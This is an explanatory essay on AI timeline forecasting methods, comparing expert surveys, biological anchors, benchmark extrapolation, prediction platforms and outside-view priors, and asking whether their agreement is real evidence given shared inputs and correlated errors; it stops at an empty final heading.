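# Does agreement among AI timeline forecasting methods count as evidence?

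## What methods are used to date transformative AI?

AI timeline forecasting estimates when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability or have a stated effect on the world. It doesn't belong to any one academic discipline. Survey researchers, analysts at charitable foundations, AI safety groups and hobbyist forecasters all practice it, using very different methods. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organization RAND, describes a shift in forecast dates over five years from the middle of the century toward the near term. Some of the dates now fall close together, and anyone who has to plan around AI will want to know how much weight to give that agreement.

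### What the forecasts are trying to date

The broadest target is transformative AI. *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016) defines it as AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or larger than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. Holden Karnofsky, writing for Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, wanted a term based on AI's consequences. Since "comparable to the industrial revolution" leaves a lot to judgment, he added a more detailed test with several ways to pass. AI might do all the work of human scientists in developing a technology that then drives such a transition. It might perform, unaided and at about the cost of human labor, the tasks that made up most full-time jobs or more than half of world wages in 2016. Or a technology built around AI, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, might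 drive the transition itself.

A machine does not have to resemble a person to meet this definition. A system that read the scientific literature, proposed hypotheses and designed experiments could qualify even if it failed at most other things people do. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) pointed out that older terms in the field imply we should be concerned mainly about systems that are human-like or sufficiently general.

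Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is the best known of those older terms. It means, roughly, AI that matches or beats skilled people at nearly all cognitive work, but the exact threshold varies between forecasts. Some definitions include a cost condition, others include a list of tests, and others require the system to pursue goals without human direction. A date for AGI is therefore of little use without the definition behind it.

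Expert surveys use the term high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues defined HLMI as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and asked respondents to consider feasibility and ignore adoption. An earlier survey set a lower bar for HLMI, requiring machines that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person.

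Forecasters also differ over which event they are dating. Sarma and colleagues distinguish the date a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, from the date it is widely deployed and the date it measurably changes productivity or security. In their example, a researcher who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on labor until 2045 may both be right. Two forecasts can also give the same year for different events.

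### Why the median year is not the forecast

In this literature, a timeline is a probability distribution over the year in which a stated level of AI arrives. The median year is the year by which the forecast gives a 50% chance of arrival. Short accounts of a forecast often give only the median, which leaves out how the probability is spread across other years.

| By the end of | Chance that the AI has arrived |
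|---|---|
| 2030 | 10% |
| 2035 | 25% |
| 2040 | 40% |
| 2045 | 50% |
| 2060 | 65% |
| 2100 | 80% |

The median year here is 2045, but the forecaster gives only a 10% chance to the five years ending in 2045 and a 15% chance to each of the two five-year periods before that. The forecaster also gives a 25% chance of arrival by 2035, which would worry a government, and a 20% chance that the AI does not arrive this century. A second forecaster who was nearly certain of arrival between 2043 and 2047 could report the same median but disagree about most of what a planner needs to know.

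Real forecasts can also have similar medians but very different later dates. In a January 2023 review, Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, tabulated forecasts from many sources, filling some gaps by interpolation. The forecasting platform Metaculus had a median of 2039 for AGI, and the analyst Ajeya Cotra had a personal median of 2040 for transformative AI. But Metaculus didn't reach a 90% chance until 2193, more than a century after Cotra's date of 2077.

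### Computing power, and the inside and outside view

Several methods rest on how much computation goes into training an AI model. Analysts measure this in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations the computers perform during training. A raw count leaves out an important part of progress, because better algorithms let a developer reach the same performance with fewer operations. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* therefore uses two figures. "Physical FLOP" are the operations that a given year's spending and hardware can supply, and "effective FLOP" are the same operations adjusted for better algorithms. If algorithms become four times as efficient, a run of 10<sup>25</sup> physical FLOP counts as 4 × 10<sup>25</sup> effective FLOP. Forecasters call this adjusted figure effective compute.

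A forecast that works from the details of AI development (chips, budgets, algorithms, test results) takes an inside view. An outside view is based instead on how often, and how quickly, comparable efforts have succeeded. An inside view can miss obstacles that nobody has thought of yet, while an outside view depends on which efforts the forecaster counts as comparable.

### Five families of method

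Expert surveys collect the opinions of AI researchers. For the 2023 round of the largest series, the organizers contacted around 20,000 researchers who had published in six leading venues, and 2,778 (15%) replied, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. Each person who got the question about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) gave three pairs of a year and a probability. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points and averaged the curves into a single distribution, which gives a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027 and 50% by 2047. The questionnaire takes about 15 minutes, which leaves little time for anything but the essentially off-the-cuff answers that Karnofsky had complained of in earlier surveys.

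The biological anchors model, which Cotra built for Open Philanthropy in 2020, starts from the one known example of general intelligence. It treats computation as the key bottleneck, which turns a vague question about "when" into one about FLOP, as Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors* explains. Cotra estimated the computation needed to train a transformative system from quantities such as the brain's processing over a human lifetime or the total computation of evolution. These estimates range from about 10<sup>24</sup> to 10<sup>52</sup> FLOP. The model combines them with forecasts of algorithmic progress, hardware prices and willingness to spend to calculate the probability, year by year, that somebody can afford the training run. Its headline date fell in the 2050s, which Astral Codex Ten's retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, no longer considers plausible.

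Benchmark extrapolation extends the trend in measured AI capabilities until it crosses some threshold. The best-known measure is the time horizon, from the testing organization METR. It is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. Suppose, for illustration, that the best model handles one-day tasks and the horizon doubles every six months. Models would then reach month-long tasks (about 20 working days) in a little over two years and year-long tasks (about 250) in four. The forecast therefore depends heavily on the threshold, and there is no agreed way to choose one.

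The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, ran into this problem. Its model originally used time horizons to set the effective compute required for an "automated coder," an AI so good at coding that a leading lab would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI to code. The group's *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) acknowledges that nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to that milestone, or whether any finite one does. It proposes other ways to set the requirement, including one based on how much AI already speeds up software engineers.

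Prediction platforms such as Metaculus and Manifold combine probabilities or bets from many participants into a forecast that changes as people update their views. According to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, the Metaculus question on AGI has drawn nearly 2,000 responses, and in February 2026 the forecast was a 25% chance by 2029 and 50% by 2033. Platforms eventually have to settle their questions, so they need conditions that someone can check. The Metaculus question has four. Sarma and colleagues think that such conditions narrow the target and probably make platform dates earlier than survey dates. Participants have a good collective record on near-term political and economic events, but it is unknown whether that skill carries over to a question like this one.

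Outside-view priors deliberately use very little information. In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Tom Davidson (2021) imagined someone who had been isolated since AI research began in 1956. This person knew only the annual inputs to that research, such as researcher-years and computation, and that AGI had not yet arrived. Davidson combined those facts with a rough estimate, based on other ambitious technologies, of how likely such a project is to succeed early on. The result is a probability of AGI by each future year, with a central estimate of about 8% by 2036. By AGI he meant programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more money.

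Epoch AI's review also covered models based on the number of research insights achieved so far, the gaps between past leaps in economic growth, and estimates of when scientists could scan and simulate a whole brain. These models have had less influence on the debate.

### Models and judgments

The same review divides forecasts into model-based and judgment-based. A model-based forecast is a distribution calculated explicitly from stated assumptions and numerical inputs. Biological anchors and Davidson's prior are model-based, and so is benchmark extrapolation when a group writes the calculation down. A judgment-based forecast is what a person or group believes after considering whatever they think is relevant, with no explicit model behind the final number. Surveys and prediction platforms collect judgment-based forecasts.

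Epoch AI likened model-based forecasts to forming a prior, the belief a person starts with, and judgment-based forecasts to forming a posterior, the belief a person holds after seeing the evidence. The comparison is rough, because a thoughtful forecaster's evidence includes the published models. A judgment can therefore already reflect a model, and a reader who lists the two side by side may be counting the model twice.

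Some forecasts that are listed separately share sources. Karnofsky's 2021 essay *AI Timelines* put an expert survey, biological anchors and Davidson's prior in one table as different "angles" on the question. Drawing on all of them, he estimated about a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2060. He then remarked that his probabilities were not far from those of AI researchers, whose survey also gave 50% at about 2060 and was the first row of his table. He was open about his sources and made the remark only to show that he was not contradicting the experts. But Epoch AI's review later listed his forecast as a separate entry among the judgments, along with a newer round of the survey. The review also includes Cotra's work twice, as the biological anchors model and as her personal 2022 forecast, which she derived from the same model with updated inputs.

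Forecasters' judgments do not merely repeat the models. In Epoch AI's comparison, the judgments tended to give earlier dates than the explicit models did. Epoch AI inferred that a good deal of information or reasoning from outside the models had influenced them, most likely recent progress in machine learning. It could not determine whether the forecasters had rejected the models' reasoning or had accepted it and used different inputs. This matters because a forecaster who keeps a model and changes one input still relies on the rest of its assumptions.

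### Several pieces of evidence, or one?

Sarma and colleagues describe surveys, prediction markets and compute-based models as independent approaches, and they argue that a shared shift toward earlier dates "strengthens the signal." People make a similar argument about the dates themselves, that such different methods are unlikely to produce similar years by chance. Both arguments depend on the methods being independent. Sarma and colleagues make one exception to independence, for the large technology companies, whose spending on AI and bold predictions about it reinforce each other.

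When several methods point to similar years, their agreement could be several pieces of evidence or one piece counted several times. The methods may each reflect something true about the pace of AI, in which case their agreement deserves real weight. But they may also share inputs. If different methods use the same estimate of growth in computing power, for example, an error in that estimate shifts all of their dates together. Forecasters may also read one another's published dates and move toward them. Or, when a model has parameters that nobody can measure, its builder may pick values that produce the date people already expected.

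## How closely do the methods agree?

In 2021 two of the methods agreed closely. Karnofsky's table from that year gave about a 50% chance by 2060 from an expert survey and about the same chance by 2055 from the biological anchors model. Davidson's prior, in the same table, was far from both estimates.

| | By 2036 | By 2060 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert survey | about 20% | about 50% | about 70% |
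| Biological anchors | more than 10% | about 50% (by 2055) | about 80% |
| Davidson's prior | 8% | 13% | 20% |
| Karnofsky's own estimate | more than 10% | about 50% | about two-thirds |

The survey and the biological anchors model both give at least a 50% chance of AGI by 2060, while Davidson's prior gives 13%.

Karnofsky did not treat this as a conflict. He listed the survey and biological anchors as probability estimates but put Davidson's prior in a separate group, "angles on the burden of proof." He concluded from the prior that, because AI research has a short history and fast-growing investment, nobody should be too surprised if transformative AI came soon. That is a fair use of a prior, but it left the lowest figures in the table out of the comparison, and they need to be included when judging whether the methods agree.

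The burden-of-proof group also includes a result that supports the case for agreement. David Roodman's *Modelling the Human Trajectory* projects the past growth of the world economy forward. According to Karnofsky, it implies "explosive" growth, meaning more than 30% a year, by sometime between 2043 and 2065. The survey's date and the biological anchors date both fall inside that range, which Roodman reached from economic history. But he was estimating when the economy would reach a certain growth rate, not when a certain kind of AI would be built.

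The table supports Karnofsky's remark that his probabilities "aren't too far off" from the researchers' for 2060 and 2100. But a minority of the researchers, who were given slightly different wording, gave much later dates, and all the researchers were forecasting human-level machine intelligence rather than transformative AI. Karnofsky combined the two targets into one set of probabilities because he considered the survey's target at least as demanding as his own, so including it would, if anything, make his figures too low.

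### Ten forecasts in January 2023

Epoch AI's review allows a wider comparison, with five models and five judgments. One of the judgments comes from Samotsvety, a team with strong results in forecasting contests.

| Forecast | By 2050 | By 2100 | Median year |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Models* | | | |
| Biological anchors (inside view) | 47% | 78% | 2052 |
| Whole brain emulation (inside view) | 25% | 88% | 2064 |
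| Davidson's prior (outside view) | 11% | 20% | after 2100 |
| Leaps in economic growth (outside view) | 8% | 21% | after 2100 |
| Count of research insights (outside view) | 8% | 15% | after 3000 |
| Weighted average of models | 27% | 54% | 2089 |
| *Judgments* | | | |
| Metaculus, October 2022 | 63% | 83% | 2039 |
| Cotra's personal forecast | 60% | 97% | 2040 |
| Samotsvety | 60% | 89% | 2043 |
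| Researcher survey, 2022 | 40% | 74% | 2059 |
| Karnofsky | 44% | 67% | 2060 |
| Weighted average of judgments | 57% | 88% | 2045 |

The averages for the models and the judgment-based forecasts are 44 years apart. Epoch AI's staff weighted each forecast by how much they trusted it, then averaged probabilities for the models and odds for the judgments. This difference in averaging doesn't explain the gap, because the models reach only about 51% by 2100 even when their odds are averaged instead.

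The models' average is 2089, but no model has a median near that date. Two have medians of 2064 or earlier, and the other three have medians after 2100. The average also depends heavily on the biological anchors model, which had half the total weight. Without that model, and with the other four weights kept in proportion, the chance of arrival by 2100 drops from about a half to about a quarter.

The three outside-view models agree most closely, though people seldom mention this when they discuss convergence. They start from different material, yet they give chances of 8% to 11% by 2050 and 15% to 21% by 2100. If agreement between different methods is evidence, theirs supports a late date. Epoch AI attributed the late dates to the large probability these models leave for arrival centuries from now, most likely in futures where AI needs several breakthroughs that nobody has foreseen. The inside-view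 models instead project forward inputs that people already understand.

The two inside-view medians, 2052 and 2064, are only 12 years apart, but the 2064 median is for whole brain emulation. Epoch AI suggested treating it as something like a latest date for transformative AI if machine learning proves very slow or fails, so it is a weak check on a model of machine learning.

The judgment-based forecasts form two clusters. Metaculus, Cotra and Samotsvety fall between 2039 and 2043, while the researcher survey and Karnofsky are at 2059 and 2060. Samotsvety had only recently moved to the earlier cluster from considerably later dates, and Epoch AI thought a large factor in the change was a shift of weight from outside-view models to inside-view ones. Part of the closeness in 2023 therefore came from forecasters giving less weight to the models that disagreed.

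Some of the table's precision is also artificial. Karnofsky published probabilities for only three target years, and Epoch AI fitted a curve to two of them. The curve implies a 24% chance by 2030, but his only near-term estimate was "more than 10%" by 2036.

### The dates in 2026

By 2026 several forecasts had moved much earlier, but the spread was still wide. The most carefully specified of them is in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which reports the eighth wave of its regular survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). The panel includes AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters (people with a proven record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments). Between 20 April and 11 May 2026 the institute asked them about a commercially available AI system that outperforms a 90th-percentile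 professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. Running the system must also cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labor.

Panelists estimated the chance that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that such a system exists. They also estimated the year, assuming this happens. The median expert put the chance at 80% and the year at 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The median superforecaster gave 80% and 2047.

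These dates are conditional, while most of the other forecasts are not. Multiplying the experts' two answers gives only about a 40% chance of arrival by 2050, and the combined probability doesn't reach 50% until the late 2050s. The calculation is rough because it combines medians from separate questions, but it shows that the headline year makes the panel look more confident of arrival by mid-century than it was.

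The AI Futures Project is at the other extreme. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026) gave medians for the automated coder of mid-2028 from Daniel Kokotajlo and mid-2030 from Eli Lifland. On 10 November the group brought its dates forward again. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expected a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027, which means, roughly, that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the best human researchers without AI. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. The biggest influence on the change was METR's estimate that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. All these dates assume that nobody deliberately slows development by much.

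Mowshowitz (2026) accepted METR's estimate and agreed with the direction of the change, but did not go as far as some others. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and worried that some people were treating full superintelligence that year as the expected outcome rather than a possibility.

Forecasts on prediction platforms fall between those of the panel and the AI Futures Project. In February, the main Metaculus question on AGI gave a 50% chance by 2033. AI Digest's *Timeline of AI forecasts*, which combines forecasts from Metaculus and Manifold, gave a 32% chance of AGI before 2028, 55% before 2030 and 72% before 2035 as of its 26 June update. The list has no single definition of AGI, and it gives an 80% chance before 2039 but 78% before 2040, which is impossible for a single event. Differences of a few points therefore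 mean little.

Grace and colleagues collected answers to the large researcher survey earlier, in October 2023. Its 2047 date for HLMI was 13 years earlier than the 2022 round's. In a separate survey about AI progress in 2025, a self-selected group of forecasters gave a median of 2030 for AI better than humans at every cognitive task, according to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*.

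| Forecaster | When | Target | 50% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project authors | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher, if nobody slows development | 2027 |
| AI Futures Project authors | November 2026 | AI that can automate all white-collar work, on the same condition | around the start of 2028 |
| Metaculus and Manifold combined | June 2026 | AGI, no single definition | 2029 |
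| Participants in the AI progress survey | 2025 | Better than humans at every cognitive task | 2030 |
| Metaculus AGI question | February 2026 | Four checkable conditions | 2033 |
| AI researchers | October 2023 | Every task, better and more cheaply than humans | 2047 |
| LEAP superforecasters | April–May 2026 | LEAP's AGI, if it comes before 2100 | 2047 |
| LEAP experts | April–May 2026 | LEAP's AGI, if it comes before 2100 | 2050 |

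The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) compared some of the same sources and found "nothing close to an expert consensus," which is still a fair description a year later.

### Different targets or different beliefs?

Some of this spread comes from differences in what is being forecast. The targets in Mowshowitz's list extend to the point after which human decisions no longer matter. Wording also matters a great deal, even within one survey. Researchers who gave 2047 as the year AI could do every task gave 2116 for the full automation of every occupation.

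Forecasts of different targets can also produce similar dates. The LEAP experts' 2050 is close to the AI researchers' 2047, but the researchers were dating machines that can do every task, including physical work. LEAP left out physical work and allowed the AI to cost five times as much as a person. LEAP's target is therefore much easier on ability and running cost, yet its date is slightly later. In other ways LEAP's target is harder, because the system must be on sale and most of the panel must recognize it, while the researchers were told to ignore adoption. The three-year difference grows to about ten years once LEAP's date is made unconditional.

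LEAP's answers show how much the choice of target can matter. The panel also rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale, with electricity at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. On average, the experts gave a 24% chance to level 9 and 11% to level 10, for a 35% chance of an impact at least as large as agriculture's. An impact that large is close to the usual meaning of transformative AI. Yet their AGI answers imply only about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. Either many panelists think AI can transform the world without meeting the AGI definition, or their answers to the two questions don't fit together well. In either case, 2050 is probably too late to use as the panel's date for transformative AI.

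The gap between LEAP and the AI Futures Project is much harder to explain by differences in definition. The project's later milestone is an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. This is a higher standard of ability than LEAP's, yet the project's date is about 20 years earlier. The November report was not the main cause of the gap, since Kokotajlo's median for that milestone was already less than two and a half years away in August, according to a reader's comment on the *Q2.5 2026 timelines update*. LEAP's requirements about cost, sale and recognition could explain part of the gap, as could the project's assumption that nobody slows development, but they seem unlikely to explain all 20 years.

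Asking several people the same question is a cleaner test. *AI Timelines*, a 2023 written dialogue with the same title as Karnofsky's essay, contains estimates from Cotra, Kokotajlo (then at OpenAI) and Ege Erdil of Epoch AI of how long it would be until AI could do 99% of the jobs that people were then doing fully remotely. Each had spent at least hundreds of hours on the subject. Their medians were 4 years for Kokotajlo, 13 for Cotra and 40 for Erdil, or roughly 2027, 2036 and 2063.

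Kokotajlo and Cotra both asked how much computation AGI needs and when developers will have it. Kokotajlo's estimate of the requirement was a few factors of ten lower than Cotra's. He gave less weight to the comparison with the human brain and expected developers could do most of the training on short tasks, adding only a little on long ones. For a few years developers could scale up just by buying more of the available chips, but after that the chip industry itself would have to grow faster. Kokotajlo also thought transformative AI would probably arrive before that point, while Cotra thought it would probably come later.

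Erdil's disagreement was different. He gave a 50% chance that a compute-based model by Davidson, separate from his prior, had captured all or most of what mattered. If such models were basically right, he expected to end up agreeing with Cotra about remote jobs. If they were wrong, he saw no other clear path to AGI and fell back on much longer timescales. So most of the 27-year gap between him and Cotra came from how much each trusted this type of model, and very little came from what they thought it implied.

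Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a continuing disagreement between Erdil, who argued for multi-decade timelines, and Lifland, whose median for AGI was then around 2031. A crucial difference is whether they expect large benchmark gains to lead to large effects in the wider world. Two people can therefore predict the same benchmark scores but differ by decades on when AGI will arrive.

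### Which forecasts have come together

The researcher survey and biological anchors have the longest record of agreement. They were five years apart in Karnofsky's table and seven years apart in Epoch AI's review. In October 2023 the survey's date moved to 2047, earlier than the model's 2052, but by then Cotra no longer held her original date. Her estimate of 13 years in the dialogue implies about 2036 for automating remote jobs, which is an easier target than the survey's.

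Forecasting platforms still give much earlier dates than expert surveys. In Epoch AI's review, the Metaculus date was 20 years earlier than the researchers' date. In 2026, the platforms' dates were 14 to 21 years earlier than LEAP's. The gap has grown relative to the time remaining. The researchers' expected wait was a little over twice as long as Metaculus's in the first comparison, and the LEAP experts' was more than three times as long in the second.

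Whether to measure closeness in years or as a ratio is debatable. The same reader of the August update pointed out that Kokotajlo's and Lifland's dates had not moved closer together, although the two share a model, and that the ratio between their waiting times had been growing. Lifland replied that ratios mislead at short range, since medians of one day and ten days would call for much the same response. He also objected to using plain differences in years, because a one-year gap matters more when the event is near. He still found the lack of convergence somewhat concerning. In the November update, the whole group's expected dates for a superhuman AI researcher fell within a single year.

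The forecasts agree more about the direction of change, though they can all move the same way and remain decades apart. The researcher survey's estimate moved 13 years earlier in one round, and the AI Futures Project moved its dates earlier three times in 2026. Over nine months, LEAP's experts and superforecasters both raised their ratings of AI's likely impact by 2040, the superforecasters by about twice as much as the experts.

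Outside-view priors have never given the same median year as the platforms or the surveys. On near-term odds, though, LEAP's experts are closer to Davidson's prior than to the platforms. Davidson gave AGI an 8% chance by 2036, the LEAP experts' answers imply about 20% by 2039, and the combined list from Metaculus and Manifold gives 80% before 2039.

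## When does agreement between methods count as evidence?

In 2021 the researcher survey and the biological anchors model gave dates five years apart. Anyone reassured by that assumes that if one date had been badly wrong, the other would probably have been different. Philosophers of science and statisticians have studied this kind of inference since the 1960s, mostly for ecological models, laboratory instruments and expert panels.

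### Independent errors

Good forecasts of the same event should resemble one another because they estimate the same thing. The strength of their agreement as evidence depends on whether their errors are independent. Two forecasts are conditionally independent if, given the true outcome, knowing one forecast's error doesn't help you predict the other's. For example, two thermometers in the same room will give similar readings all year, which counts in their favor. But if both hang beside the radiator, both will read too high when it is on, and the second will add very little information to the first.

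Suppose a method gives the answer "by 2050" with probability 0.8 if transformative AI will arrive by then, and with probability 0.3 if it will not. One such answer multiplies the odds of arrival by 0.8/0.3, or about 2.7, so someone who starts from even odds should move to 73%. If three such methods all give this answer, and their answers are conditionally independent, the odds rise from the same starting point to about 19 to 1, or 95%.

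Now suppose there is a 50% chance that all three methods repeat a single source. If AI will arrive by 2050, the chance of three matching answers is the average of 0.8 (one source) and 0.8<sup>3</sup> = 0.512 (three sources), which is 0.656. If it won't, the chance is the average of 0.3 and 0.3<sup>3</sup> = 0.027, or about 0.164. The ratio is 4 to 1, so the probability that AI will arrive by 2050 rises only to 80%. The second and third methods add 7 points, instead of the 22 they would add if they were known to be independent. Matching answers are also evidence of a common source, and three of them raise the probability of a single source from 50% to 67%.

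| Methods, all answering "by 2050" | Probability if they are independent | Probability if there is a one-half chance of a single source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 73% |
| 2 | 88% | 79% |
| 3 | 95% | 80% |
| 5 | 99% | 79% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 75% |

If the methods may share a source, more agreement eventually lowers the probability that AI is on its way. Each method misses a fifth of the time even when AI is on its way, so ten independent methods would seldom all agree. If all ten do agree, they probably share a source, and one source alone supports a probability of 73%. The one-half in this example is invented, and much of the argument about convergence in AI timelines is about what that number should be.

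### What correlated forecasts are worth

Forecasts more often share part of their error than all of it. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones. They found the upper limits on precision "remarkably low." In the simplest case there are n forecasts with errors of the same typical size, and every pair of errors has the same correlation ρ. The effective number of forecasts is then

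n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

Suppose the errors of five forecasts each have a standard deviation of 10 years (a variance of 100) and a correlation of 0.6 with one another. Then 60 of that variance is shared by all five forecasts and 40 is specific to each. Averaging divides the 40 by five, leaving 8, but leaves the 60 unchanged. The average therefore has a variance of 68 and a typical error of about 8.2 years, compared with 4.5 years for five independent forecasts. By the formula, the five are worth about 1.5 independent forecasts. Adding more forecasts of the same kind doesn't reduce the shared variance, so the typical error never falls below 7.7 years.

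Adding one unrelated forecast can reduce the error more than adding any number of related ones. Even if its typical error were 12 years, worse than any of the five, a properly weighted combination would bring the error down to about 6.8 years. *Why Are Experts Correlated?* (Broomell and Budescu, 2009) describes a similar result by Robin Hogarth, that adding experts who lower the group's average correlation helps more than adding the most accurate individuals. Two forecasts whose errors have a correlation of −0.5 are worth four independent ones, so agreement between a method that tends to give dates that are too early and one that tends to give dates that are too late would be especially valuable. Outside-view priors and prediction platforms might be such a pair, if they ever agreed.

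Experts' judgments in other fields have been highly correlated. Broomell and Budescu report an average correlation of 0.60 among 13 *Time* magazine staff who forecast the magazine's annual page sales, 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine, 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modeling and 0.84 to 0.97 in sports. They present these as correlations between judges, but the formula requires correlations between errors. If experts all tracked the truth closely, their judgments would be highly correlated even though they had little error in common.

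Cooke (2025), in *Wisdom or Madness*, reports a measure closer to what the formula requires. He took 40 panels of at least ten experts, with 10,189 forecasts of quantities whose true values later became known, and recorded where each true value fell within each expert's probability distribution. The average correlation between experts on this measure was 0.39. If their errors were equally correlated, a panel of ten would be equivalent to about 2.2 independent experts, and a panel of any size to at most 2.6.

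Cooke also found that agreement among experts did not predict how well a panel performed. The experts who agreed most with their colleagues tended to be the more accurate members of panels whose stated ranges were generally accurate, and the less accurate members of inaccurate panels. A reader therefore needs some other reason to trust a group before its agreement is reassuring. But Cooke's panels consisted of specialists with similar training who followed the same literature, so the finding bears more on agreement within a survey of AI researchers than on agreement between the survey and a model.

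His data raise another problem for the formula, which assumes that errors have a stable typical size. The experts' percentage errors had such fat tails (occasional misses so large that they dominate the average) that their running average never settled. Errors in AI forecasts could well behave the same way. A forecast can be a few years too late or a century or more too early, and a standard deviation of 10 years describes that spread poorly.

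### Agreement between false models

Nobody can estimate ρ from past errors when the forecasts concern a single event that has not happened. Population biologists had a similar difficulty with models too simple to be true. Levins (1966) wrote in *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology* that there is always room to doubt whether a result comes from the essentials of a model or from its simplifications. He proposed treating the same problem with several models that share a biological assumption but simplify in different ways. If they lead to similar results, he considered the result robust, meaning that it depends little on the simplifications in any one model.

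Levins applied this to the proposition that species in an uncertain environment evolve to use a broad range of conditions. One model allowed only two distinct habitats, and another allowed a continuous range of environments. He used both to find the best possible population, ignoring genetics, so he added a third model with a simple genetic system to check that natural selection could produce that population. All three models supported the proposition.

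Levins also gave an example of agreement that he refused to count as evidence. A standard equation for population growth implies that species capable of faster growth have smaller average populations, and a quite different system of equations for predators and prey gives the same result. Levins traced both results to an unintended feature that the models share. In each, the growth-rate term also speeds up the crash when a population is too large, which may not happen in nature. Adding a term for outside predation to the first equation could reverse the result.

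Wimsatt (1981), in *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination*, extended the idea to science in general. If each step in an argument has a 20% chance of being wrong, an argument that needs three steps fails 49% of the time. If three independent arguments for the same conclusion each have a 20% chance of failing, all three fail less than 1% of the time. Wimsatt concluded that a theory with many routes to the same result is safer than one with a single elegant derivation. He also warned that scientists often assume independence where there is none, which produces "illusory robustness."

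His main case was group selection, in which evolution favors traits because they help whole groups survive or multiply. The biologist Michael Wade surveyed twelve mathematical models, almost all of which predicted that group selection would rarely matter. Yet in his own experiments with flour beetles, group selection was strong enough to overwhelm individual selection in the opposite direction. Wade then found five unrealistic assumptions in the models, each of which weakened group selection. Every model included at least three of them, and five models included all five.

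Both supporters and skeptics of group selection built these models, so their differing opinions had not made their errors independent. Wimsatt blamed shared habits of simplification. Similarly, if a bullish and a bearish AI forecaster enter different numbers in the same spreadsheet, neither will notice an error in how the spreadsheet works.

Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober objected in 1993 that even a clear case of robustness proves little. If at least one model in a set is known to be true, anything all the models imply is true. But if every model is false, or nobody knows whether any is true, their shared implication may be false. They added that Levins had asked for models with a common assumption, which guarantees that the models are not independent.

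In *A Response to Orzack and Sober*, Levins (1993) replied that the objection treats a partly true model as simply false. If the models' common core implies the result when combined with each of the differing parts in turn, and those parts cover all the plausible alternatives, then the core implies the result whichever alternative is correct. The exercise is therefore meant to test the common core. On his account, scientists use observations to choose the core and again to check its predictions.

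I think this answers the objection, but it also limits what the agreement can establish.

When models share core assumptions but differ in their details, agreement among them supports the claim that their result follows from those assumptions. Several timeline models, for example, share core assumptions about computing power. If they all give dates in the 2050s, that indicates that the date follows from these assumptions whichever details are right. That agreement is not evidence for the assumptions, so confidence in the date also requires separate support for them.

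In 2010, Kuorikoski and colleagues made a stronger case for robustness. They argued that robust results in economics guard against error because those results do not depend on particular falsehoods. Their argument relied on a form of probabilistic independence between models. Harris (2021), in *The epistemic value of independent lies*, argued that models can't feasibly have that independence. A reply, *Derivational Robustness and Independence*, concedes this, and also that a result isn't true merely because a set of models entails it, but argues that robustness still has more modest benefits.

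### Is more variety always better?

In *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments* (2002) and a book the following year, Bovens and Hartmann used a simple model to test whether two different instruments provide better evidence than one instrument used twice, as most people would expect. In the model, an instrument is either perfectly reliable or a randomizer, which gives a positive reading with some fixed probability whatever the truth is. The experimenter doesn't know which.

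Suppose an instrument has a 20% chance of being reliable and otherwise acts as a randomizer that gives a positive reading 20% of the time. From even odds, one positive reading raises the probability of the hypothesis to 69%. A positive reading from a second, independent instrument raises it to 84%, but a second positive reading from the *first* instrument raises it to 88%. A randomizer would seldom give two positives in a row, so the repeat makes it more likely that the instrument works. Hartmann and Bovens (2001) reported in an earlier version that one instrument can sometimes confirm a hypothesis more than several.

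This reversal occurs only if an unreliable instrument makes a fresh random draw each time. In *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, Claveau (2013) treated unreliable sources as systematically biased and found that variety was valuable again. If the faulty instrument in the example always repeats its first reading, using it twice leaves the probability at 69%, while using two instruments still gives 84%. AI timelines are closer to this case, since a model with a wrong parameter will give the same wrong date every time someone runs it. But Claveau found that when sources can be partly independent, more independence doesn't always strengthen confirmation.

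*Varieties of Error and Varieties of Evidence in Scientific Inference* (2023) points out that both treatments assume an unreliable source provides no relevant information. A flawed forecast usually provides some. Still, Bovens and Hartmann's result shows that variety can't replace evidence that a particular method works. A forecasting method with a long run of correct dates could deserve more weight than several untested methods that agree, but no method has such a record for transformative AI.

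### Ruling out rival explanations

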